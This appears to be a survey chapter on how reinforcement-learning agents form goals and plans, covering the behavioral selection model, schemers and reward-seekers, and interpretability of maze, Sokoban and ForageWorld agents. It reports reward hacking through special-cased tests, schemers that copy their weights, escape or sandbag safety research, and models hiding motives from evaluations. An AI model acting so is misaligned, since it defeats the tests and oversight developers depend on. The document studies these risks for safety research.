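Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a looser definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, is designed to do this. It generates many action sequences, predicts their results with a learned model of the environment, scores them with a learned model of reward, and refines the sequences. Ordinary policy networks lack these components,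 and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks plan implicitly. They expect such planning to become much more common, because it makes good use of limited data and helps in tasks where early choices matter much later.

They also expect the goals to extend beyond the training tasks. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, but which also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" has fewer conditions than "follow instructions in English", so it may be simpler for a network to represent. A goal with no time limit might also be simpler than one with a limit. The InstructGPT example gives some support to this view, but the model had probably learned from text how English and French correspond before any reinforcement learning.

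Ngo and colleagues assume that a policy is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. These include unintended goals. If human graders often reward false but persuasive answers, "convince the grader" is more consistently correlated with reward than "tell the truth". Tampering with the grading process can bring reward on any task. Varied training doesn't remove correlations that hold across most tasks. For instance, many Minecraft projects begin with gathering materials, so an agent trained on all of them might come to gather materials for their own sake.

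### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) covers context-bound rules, reward-seeking and long-term plans in one framework. The framework starts with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern may be active only in certain contexts, like the grabbing rule of Turner's rubbish-collecting robot.

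A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the AI's actions. It is high if removing the pattern would change the probabilities of actions a good deal in many contexts. As an illustration, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest comparing the policy $\pi$ with the policy $\pi'$ that remains after somebody disables the pattern:

$$\text{influence in situation } s = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

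The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose that 90% of the time, a coding model facing a difficult test writes a special case, which is a line that returns the expected answer for that test alone. If disabling the pattern reduced this to 10%, the pattern's influence there would be about 1.76. In a conversation about cooking, where disabling the pattern changes nothing, its influence would be zero.

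Some patterns are motivations. An X-seeking motivation favours actions that the AI expects to lead to X, where X may be anything from long-term power to a closing bracket after every opening one. "Motivation" here describes behaviour, and Mallen and Shlegeris do not claim that the network contains a separate part for each one. They admit that any behaviour can be described this way, since X can be whatever the AI did. Calling an agent an X-seeker therefore explains little unless we also ask which motivations training would strengthen.

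To answer that, they draw a causal graph. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades the work. Simplified to one line, the graph looks like this:

$$\text{actions}\to\text{tests passed, model's score}\to\text{reward}\to\text{influence in deployment}\to\text{long-term effects}$$

Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that favoured rewarded actions, so reward increases those patterns' influence in deployment, when people use the AI for real work. To estimate how strongly training selects a pattern, one can work out which actions it would lead the AI to choose, then follow the causal links to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment.

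It is often possible to predict whether training will strengthen a motivation to pursue X by finding X on the graph and asking whether competent pursuit of X would also raise reward. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the training logs, which record the reward but do not affect it. If the agent can edit the logs, it does so and earns no extra reward, so training does not strengthen the motivation. If it cannot edit them, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the reward and the logged number. Training then strengthens the motivation, even though the agent is not pursuing reward itself.

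### One faulty test and three kinds of agent

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motivation that training would select most strongly under this model. Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment or a close cause of it, such as reward, so reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker. Schemers want something after deployment, such as long-term power, and seek influence in deployment as a means to it. Kludges combine narrower drives, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, in proportions that happen to produce the highest reward.

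A coding task might have ten tests, one of which wrongly requires an adding function to return 5 for 2 + 2. Code earns one point for each test it passes and up to five more from the reward model. Correct code passes nine tests and code with a special case for 2 + 2 passes all ten, so they earn 14 and 15 points if the reward model gives both full marks.

| Agent | Reason for the special case | Reward in training | In deployment, told that graders now penalise special cases | In deployment, able to copy its own weights unnoticed |
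|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | It expects a higher reward | 15 | Reports the faulty test | Leaves them alone unless it expects a reward for copying |
| Schemer that wants long-term power | High reward helps it reach deployment unchanged | 15 | Reports the faulty test as long as it needs to look useful | Copies them |
| Kludge that includes a drive to pass listed tests | The test is on the list | 15 | Writes the special case anyway | Leaves them alone, because none of its drives concern them |

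An agent that only wanted to give the user correct code would earn a reward of 14. Whenever the reward is flawed in this way, training works against the motivation the designers intended.

The behaviour in the last two columns follows from idealised definitions, and the paper lists several complications. Schemers may give up some reward to pursue their goal in other ways, such as escaping, making a deal with the developers or deliberately doing poor safety research. They may also mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught. A schemer can also have different goals in different contexts. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, has schemed on behalf of animal welfare in some contexts and of harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemes.

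A kludge can also vary with context. Anthropic researchers produced a model that exploits flawed rewards when it writes code but behaves well in chat. Mallen and Shlegeris use a form of the argument from generality against very piecemeal kludges. They argue that when an AI has no suitable drive for a new training environment but knows what would earn reward there, training strengthens whatever general motivation leads it to act on that knowledge. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising every page. A commenter replies that language models do memorise some pages, and that larger models memorise a larger share.

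The authors also explain that a kludge could survive if developers use only a handful of reward functions, because one drive for each may be enough. A thousand programming tasks that are all scored by test results and the same reward model are less varied than they look. This suggests that, in open-ended training, adding new worlds and objects may favour a general pursuit of reward less than adding new ways to earn it.

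### What selection leaves undecided

Selection by reward does not favour any of the three agents that earn 15, and it may not remove the one that earns 14. Mallen and Shlegeris call everything else that affects the outcome "implicit priors", by analogy with Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence. For example, a model might start reinforcement learning 100 times as likely to report the faulty test as to special-case it. If training multiplies the odds of special-casing by 20, the model will still be five times as likely to report the test.

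The most important prior for current language models is probably pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining still substantially shapes how these models behave after reinforcement learning. One reason is that many models probably finish training without discovering exploits that would have earned more reward, just as a corridor agent may never reach the larger coin, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour.

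Imitation of people in the training text is a rival explanation of why a model behaves well or badly. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate, and that they sometimes adopt goal-directed personas. A coding assistant might report the faulty test because it imitates conscientious programmers in its training text, without calculating reward. If so, it should behave in new situations much as such a person would, even where other behaviour would get more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris base their case for the influence of pretraining on general observation and do not measure it. They expect imitation to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning. This seems likely for behaviour that models often try, but less certain for behaviour they rarely try.

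A commenter on their post thinks the most promising ways of shaping a model's motivations already work through text. Anthropic trains models on documents about the models themselves, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification. The commenter doubts that these methods fit the framework. Mallen replies that much alignment training does use reinforcement learning, and that a causal graph can include other forms of selection.

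The remaining priors pull in different directions:

- **Simplicity** may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since a network might need fewer parameters for one goal that applies everywhere than for many separate drives.
- **Counting** favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. A commenter objects that this means little without knowing which goals networks tend to learn.
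- **Speed** favours kludges, which can act without much reasoning. It also favours fitness-seekers over schemers, who have to reason from a distant goal back to the present task.
- **Disuse** may turn schemers into fitness-seekers. A schemer that never does anything in training except earn reward might lose the unused part that says what the reward is for.

Nobody knows how much weight each of these deserves, so the model lists candidates without assigning probabilities. Training could also change an AI's beliefs instead of its motivations. After losing points for refusing to special-case a test, an AI that wants to help might conclude that developers like special cases. Unlike a reward-seeker, it would stop once they convinced it otherwise, even if special cases still earned more. Early accidents add uncertainty too. An AI penalised a few times for a crude exploit may never try a subtler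 version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that if training depends heavily on such accidents, their model will not help much in predicting motivations.

Developers also test models repeatedly before releasing them, so reward alone does not decide which patterns survive. In an honest test, for example, developers could credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows that the developers may then retrain it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, also by Mallen, contrasts this with an agent that wants influence in deployment and would refuse to avoid revealing its motivation. Rejecting every model that accepts the offer could therefore leave developers with one that hides its motivation better. Something milder may already have happened with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which seems to have become better at recognising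 evaluations partly because its developers trained it on similar material.

### Why fitness-seekers might be easier to control

Mallen and Shlegeris describe fitness-seeking as "more controllable" in one sense. A fitness-seeker is fairly likely to keep following the incentives around it after deployment, so developers can steer it by setting those incentives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that a fitness-seeker should need little retraining, because it mainly has to learn what now earns reward and can work out the rest. An accurate description of the new reward might even be enough. A corridor agent that has learned "go right" would need many rewarded steps to the left before it changed direction, whereas a reward-seeker might turn round as soon as it read that square 1 now earns more reward.

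Because a reward-seeker responds to reward, people other than its developers can also steer it if they can offer a convincing one. When nothing in its situation resembles reward, it is unclear whether it would act as though it were still in training or follow its other motivations. It also works hard only at what someone might check. Redwood Research considers this perhaps the biggest drawback, since safety research is hard to check and an AI could produce a great deal of it that merely looks good. Developers would then control only the part of the work they can measure, so they would not have control without unwanted side effects.

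Reward-seekers are more dangerous on long tasks. A reward-seeker pursues reward in the current episode, and an episode that ends after a single piece of code gives it little chance to seize power. If it treats months of deployment as one episode, taking control of the reward process might become its most reliable way of getting a high score. Redwood Research still rates schemers as more dangerous, partly because a schemer can wait for years and its copies may all work toward the same goal. Separate instances of a reward-seeker have no direct reason to increase each other's rewards.

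The model also leaves out AIs' reflection on their own aims. Oliver Habryka, commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, expects this reflection to be one of the main influences on what powerful AIs pursue. Mallen later agreed that the omission was important and wrote that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Fitness-seeking could be especially unstable under reflection. "Reward on this episode" is an awkward goal for an agent that has begun to consider running the reward process itself. An agent with even a faint long-term aim also has a reason to preserve that aim, while an agent that wants only immediate reward has no such reason. If one instance revised its goals and passed them to others through shared memory, a forecast based on training that was correct at release could be wrong a month later.

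## Do trained game agents follow heuristics or make plans?

Rules and plans can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, but game agents are small enough for researchers to read the numbers inside the network as it plays, change some of them and see how this affects the agent's play. Studies of agents in a maze, a box-pushing puzzle and an open-ended survival game have found signs of both rules and plans, sometimes in the same network.

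### Reading and editing activations

An activation is a number that a neural network computes while it processes an input. Networks that process images arrange many of their activations in grids called channels. Each position in a channel corresponds to a region of the screen, so a channel can work like a map.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a second and much simpler model that predicts some fact about the game from the activations alone. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. It multiplies the weights by the activations $g$ and adds up the results to get a score, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction:

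$$l_k = w_k\cdot g$$

A linear probe can do little working out of its own, so if it succeeds, the network has probably computed the fact already.

However, a network may contain information that it never uses. To test for use, researchers edit the activations during play and check whether the agent acts as if the fact had changed. One method is to add the probe's own weights to the activations, which always raises the score for the chosen answer:

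$$w_k\cdot(g+w_k)=l_k+\lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. Probes are mainly evidence that a network contains information, while edits to its activations are evidence that its behaviour depends on that information. The paper's example is Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used a probe to read the board from the network's activations, then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

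### A maze network with two targets

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the original CoinRun experiment, also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. The most studied agent trained on 100,000 random mazes and got a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Heading for the cheese therefore meant taking almost the same route as heading for the top-right corner.

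In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the cheese in other places. The agent sometimes fetched the cheese, sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner, and in some mazes reached neither.

To see whether these choices followed a pattern, the researchers collected about 5,000 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square, called the decision square. They used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese along the maze's paths. On mazes held back for testing, the predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese.

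Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for path length. This would be odd for an agent that compared routes, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it. The network would then resemble the corridor agent with two bids, whose bid for the coin was high only when the coin was close. The findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese placed in regions of different sizes.

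The agent fetches nearby cheese more often, but this does not by itself show that it has two separate goals, because a planner with a single fixed trade-off between cheese and corner would do the same. The effect of straight-line distance is better evidence, though it is still only a correlation.

Mini and colleagues next looked at the 128 channels of 16×16 activations about halfway through the network. By moving the cheese and watching the channels, they found 11 that tracked its position. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those the network computed for a different maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

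The most striking edit changed a single activation. The researchers set one number in one of the 11 channels to +5.5, at the position corresponding to the square where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ of the moves that lead directly to the chosen square and computed their geometric mean:

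$$(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

When the researchers edited one channel, the mean probability of each move along the path to the chosen square was 0.647, averaged over all the squares of 13×13 mazes without cheese. When they edited all 11, it was 0.695. The difference compounds with each move, so the chance of walking a ten-move path without a wasted move is 1.3% at a mean of 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

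Another type of edit worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which may be why adding it did nothing, since the agent could already see the cheese. A similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there when added, but did not keep it away when subtracted.

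These experiments show what the network heads for, but not how it finds its way there. It might plan a whole route to the cheese or the corner, or it might follow local cues at each junction.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a better test of planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* introduced a Sokoban agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). DRC is model-free, meaning it has no built-in model of the game, but like a planner, it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before its first move. Complex heuristics might produce the same effect, so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network.

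DRC is a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, in rounds called ticks. A square's new numbers depend partly on those of its neighbours, so information can spread across the board while the agent stands still.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could determine them only after each episode had ended.

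They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe that read only the 32 numbers for a square predicted both facts far better than a probe that read the board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares improved the predictions very little, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

When the probes' predictions for the whole board are drawn as arrows, the arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets. These routes change as the network computes. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both ends of a problem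 until the two searches meet.

Further evidence comes from levels built around a corridor. One box and its target stand at the entrance, and a second box and target are at the far end. The obvious first move is to push the nearer box onto the nearer target, but this blocks the corridor and ruins the level. Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for different numbers of steps before its first move:

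| Corridor length in squares | Waiting steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

A search takes longer when the corridor is longer, but a fixed rule would have no obvious reason to. When the agent didn't wait at all, it failed every level with a 14-square corridor because it pushed the box onto the target next to it. So the same network can act as if it followed a fixed rule when it has little time and avoid this mistake when it has more.

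*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the Sokoban findings into eight items, some of which are better evidence of planning than others. A network that follows good heuristics might also contain predictions of its moves several steps ahead. It is harder to explain with heuristics alone why a network would replace a route that turns out to be blocked.

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. The edit added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers tried random weights of about the same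 size.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and some sets did much better than others. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. The probe weights still did much better in most cases, but only modestly better for box routes in the first layer. Multiplying the weights by too large a factor made the edits less successful, probably because the resulting activations were unlike any in training.

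All these results come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed for the purpose. They made two sets of 25 levels, then rotated and reflected the levels to expand each set to 200. They also found some evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC network makes its plans. They studied a separately trained network and could read its plans without a probe. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high activation at a square means the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Some of these "path channels" predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others mainly predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead.

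To test the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also erased a random 37 path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan from small, local operations. Suppose a box has to reach a target below it and to its right:

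1. The network raises the activations in the path channels next to the box and the target, which gives the plan two short pieces to start from.
2. Sets of weights called plan extension kernels lengthen these pieces one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so routes mostly turn when they can't continue.
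3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the route, erasing the dead end so that another route can grow.
4. If one route goes down from the box and another goes right, the two channels suppress each other at that square, and the stronger one wins. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels, both routes stayed active.

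Each kernel works like a simple rule, such as "if the box will be pushed right from here, mark the next square too". Together the rules search for routes, reject bad ones and choose among the rest. The kernels also encode where each move leads, which makes them part of a model of the game, although nobody built such a model into the agent. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights.

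### What the probes missed

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". A probe gives weight to any channel that helps its predictions, including channels that vary with the plan but play no part in it. The researchers compared editing channels with using a probe by trying to make the agent choose a different move at 10,000 moments from ordinary play. For box movements, editing the channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and using a probe succeeded 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

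The criticism does not overturn the earlier result, since the two methods are nearly equal for boxes and the edits by Bush and colleagues did change their agent's behavior. The criticism is more serious for the agent's own movements. Probe weights redirected the agent in over 90% of the specially designed levels but failed about four times out of five in ordinary play. The networks and tests were different, and the researchers did not correct for the fact that the channels for the agent's movements only matter when it is not pushing a box. Even so, a high success rate in a few chosen levels is a poor guide to how reliably an edit will work elsewhere.

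Understanding the mechanism allowed another kind of control, extending the network's planning to larger boards. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its activations fade as a plan gets longer. On one family of zigzag levels, it failed whenever the board was larger than 15×15. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25×25. Larger factors sometimes helped but could also trap the plan on a wrong route and make the activations chaotic.

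### A planner with a slightly different aim

The Sokoban reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. Plans grow by a few squares per tick, so a shorter route usually connects the box to the target first, and the network then suppresses the other routes. This process doesn't require comparing lengths, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent them.

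The researchers separated the two explanations by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one. At a penalty of 0.1 per step, the longer route would incur at least 0.6 more in penalties.

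The network therefore follows whichever workable plan it finishes first. In training, this rule almost always led to the shorter route, much as "go right" always led to the coin in CoinRun. The rule is harmless here, and it showed up only when the network was given an artificial starting memory. But it means that even an agent that plans can use a proxy in place of what its reward measures. The network's critic, which estimates future reward, probably takes route length into account by counting the active squares. As in CoinRun, the critic and the part that chooses actions seem to have learned different things from the same rewards.

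Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser because it searches for plans and has learned to evaluate them. This fairly describes the search, but the preference for short routes is built into how the search works rather than represented as an explicit objective.

Some of the agent's choices remain unexplained. It sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can also make it adopt a different plan for no good reason. The researchers' account covers only one type of network and one game.

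### Foraging in an open-ended world

The maze and Sokoban both have a clear end point. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent in ForageWorld, an open-ended survival game on a 96×96 grid. The agent sees only the 9×11 area around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Patches of cows run out and slowly refill, so the agent can't stay at one patch indefinitely. When it dies, it starts again in a new, randomly generated world.

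The reward at each step depends on four numbers that describe the agent's body:

$$R(s_t)=0.1\times\big(1+\operatorname{sign}(\text{health}_t-5)+\operatorname{sign}(\text{food}_t-5)+\operatorname{sign}(\text{drink}_t-5)+\operatorname{sign}(\text{energy}_t-5)\big)$$

The sign function is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. An agent with all four numbers above 5 gets a reward of 0.5 per step. The reward drops to 0.3 if one number falls below 5, and to −0.3 if all four do. The formula has no term for exploring, remembering where food was or going back for more.

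The agent learned to do all three. In a new world, it first made loops that started and ended near its starting point, each covering new ground. Once it had seen most of the area, it moved more directly between patches it had already found. The researchers compare the loops to the search paths of ants and bees. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they had not expected such structured exploration, because the reward gave the agent no incentive to explore beyond the need to survive.

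That need was probably enough to make the agents explore. An agent that doesn't explore runs out of food, and once it dies it earns no more reward. Agents without a recurrent memory got trapped in small loops and died much sooner. If food never ran out, an agent could earn just as much under the same reward formula by staying beside one patch. Predicting exploration therefore requires knowing how food is distributed as well as how the reward is calculated.

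The agents' choice of patch also depended on their history. The researchers analysed 7,978 decisions by five agents to return to one patch instead of another. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and they tended to avoid those where they had met predators. These factors explained only a modest part of the choices. A planner that weighs several needs could produce this pattern, but so could a set of simple rules that each add something to a patch's appeal.

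Much of this behaviour appeared quite suddenly. Early in training, the agent mostly stayed near its starting point and waited, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 rounds of PPO (roughly 1.3 billion steps of play), it began to travel much farther, make tools more often and balance its need for food against its need for water. A forecast based on the first third of training would have missed most of this. However, the standard set-up removed about 90% of the recurrent network's connections at round 20,000, to make it sparser and easier to interpret. This may partly explain the timing, although networks that kept all their connections performed about equally well.

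### Does a forecast of position count as a plan?

The main evidence for planning in ForageWorld comes from linear models that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained to predict the agent's past and future positions from the 512 numbers in its memory. The predictions were better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the agent can plan without a built-in model of the world.

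The result depends on training the network to predict its current position relative to its starting point, as well as to maximise reward. When the researchers removed the prediction objective, the accuracy of the probes fell to chance, so reward alone did not produce a readable record or forecast of position in this network. Agents trained without the prediction objective also did worse in large worlds, though not in small ones.

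However, removing the position record that a linear probe can read had little effect on how the agents moved, so the loops and return visits evidently don't require it. The agents might store the same information in a more complicated form, or they might rely on something simpler.

A probe may be able to predict an agent's future position even if the agent isn't planning. An agent that always walks straight to the last patch where it saw a cow has a fairly predictable position 50 steps from now, though it hasn't compared any alternatives. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that an agent moving toward food may be planning a route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple heuristic, and that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish these. Probes only partly solve this problem. The Sokoban researchers could watch the agent reject routes and could change its behaviour by editing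 them. There is no comparable evidence in ForageWorld that the agent evaluates different routes or that the decoded positions influence where it goes.

### Planning and goals are separate questions

Heuristics and planning are hard to separate in the Sokoban network, because its search consists of many small learned rules. Shard theory allows for this, since it predicts that simple rules will connect into more capable ones. The network's search also works on levels that were not in its training data, which gives some support to the argument from generality. But the search is for a fairly specific task, and nothing in the results suggests that it is aimed at reward in general.

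Nor does the discovery of planning reveal what an agent is planning for. In the corridor, one test shows whether an agent can find a new route and a different test shows where it is trying to go:

| Agent | Coin moved to square 2 | Coin on square 10, direct way blocked, side passage open |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule "go right" | Misses the coin | Gets stuck |
| Follows the rule "step toward the coin" | Gets the coin | Gets stuck |
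| Plans routes to the right-hand wall | Misses the coin | Takes the side passage and gets the coin |
| Plans routes to the coin | Gets the coin | Takes the side passage and gets the coin |

The maze study resembles the first test. It placed the cheese away from the corner and found that the agent could head for either, but it did not establish whether the agent planned its route. The Sokoban studies resemble the second test. They established that the agent plans, but in their levels pushing boxes onto targets also earned reward, so an agent whose goal was to cover the targets would have made the same plans as one whose goal was reward. Telling them apart would require a level where covering the targets no longer earns reward.

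Whether an agent plans or follows heuristics matters for predicting its behavior. We can reasonably expect an agent that plans to get around an unfamiliar obstacle, but its ability to plan doesn't tell us whether it will pursue the goal its designers intended. If its goal is wrong, better planning makes the outcome worse, because the agent can get past obstacles that would have stopped a simpler one.

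## What online training teaches agents that see and act

The agents in the maze and Sokoban studies started from random parameters and output only moves. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, can recognise many objects and describe a plan before it plays its first game. This makes it harder to tell whether an agent that improves during online training has learned to see better, act better or follow a rule that happens to work.

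### One reward for many turns

At each turn, the model receives an instruction and an image of the current situation. It writes its reasoning and then an action, such as "down, left". A program extracts the action and carries it out in the environment, which returns a new image. When the task ends, the training algorithm applies the policy gradient to every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote, including the reasoning. It should leave out image tokens, because those came from the environment.

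Agents often receive a reward only at the end of a task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks of 50 to 200 steps that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Suppose an agent buying a train ticket opens the wrong menu, goes back and then completes the purchase. GRPO gives every token in that run the same positive advantage, so opening the wrong menu becomes more probable too. If another run is perfect until the agent clicks the wrong button at the end, all its correct steps become less probable. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many runs, but longer tasks need more runs.

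PPO's critic can help by estimating future reward during the task. However, the usual method of computing advantages shrinks the influence of later events by a fixed factor for every token in between. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 600 tokens later is weighted by only about 0.002. The critic can compensate if it has learned that reaching the payment page tends to lead to reward, but it has to learn that from the same late reward.

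Failures are also hard to interpret. An agent that walks into a hole in a grid game may not have seen the hole, may never have tried the safe route in training, or may be following a rule such as "go down and right" because the goal usually lay in that direction. To test these explanations, one can ask the agent about the hole, check the training runs for the safe route, and move the goal to see whether the agent still heads down and right.

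### Better acting or better seeing

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, tried to separate an agent's sight from its play. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with about three billion parameters, with GRPO in four environments. At regular intervals, they also asked it questions about still images from the same environments:

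| Environment | Task | Success before training | Success after training | Question about a still image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole | 15.62% | 78.13% | How many holes are there? |
| EzPoints | Combine two number cards to make 12 | 1.56% | 81.25% | What is the value of the circled card? |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 13.47% | 80.35% | How many boxes are there? |
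| Navigation | Find an object in a 3D house from a first-person view | Low | Similarly large gain | What object is straight ahead? |

Accuracy on the questions rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points, while task success rose by more than 60 points in the three environments with exact figures. Better vision can't be the main reason for the improvement in EzPoints, although a small gain in vision could have a large effect on play. Before training, the model already read 82.22% of the cards correctly, even though the test images were blurred, but it won almost no games, so it mostly had to learn how to play.

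For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 2,400 expert runs per environment, and its answers did not improve. They suggest that exploring and receiving feedback connects a model's words to what it sees better than imitation does. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model's own outputs make better training data than a fixed dataset. But the fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times as high and taught the model to copy reasoning that a program had generated, and either difference could have harmed its answers.

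Zhang and colleagues then used probes to look for the source of the improvement. The vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers for the language model, showed no consistent gain. In FrozenLake, probes recovered the number of holes from the encoder's output for 65.56% to 68.89% of images throughout training. In a middle layer of the language model, that figure rose from 80.56% to 91.67%, and the figure for the number of boxes in Sokoban rose from 47.86% to 63.57%.

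Before training, the model itself counted the holes correctly in only 28.89% of images, although much of the information was apparently already inside the network. The gap between the probes' accuracy and the model's may exaggerate how much information the model failed to use, because the researchers trained the probes on exactly this question, and each probe was a small neural network that could do some of the counting itself.

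One reason for the failure might be too little attention to the image. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. The researchers measured it relative to the average token:

$$\text{relative attention to the image}=\frac{\text{average attention per image token}}{\text{average attention per token of any kind}}$$

Training raised this ratio from 0.3397 to 0.3578, an increase of about 5%, while the ratio for text fell from 2.6979 to 2.6600. To test whether such a shift matters, the researchers took the untrained model and added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of image tokens in the later layers:

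$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\lambda M\right)V$$

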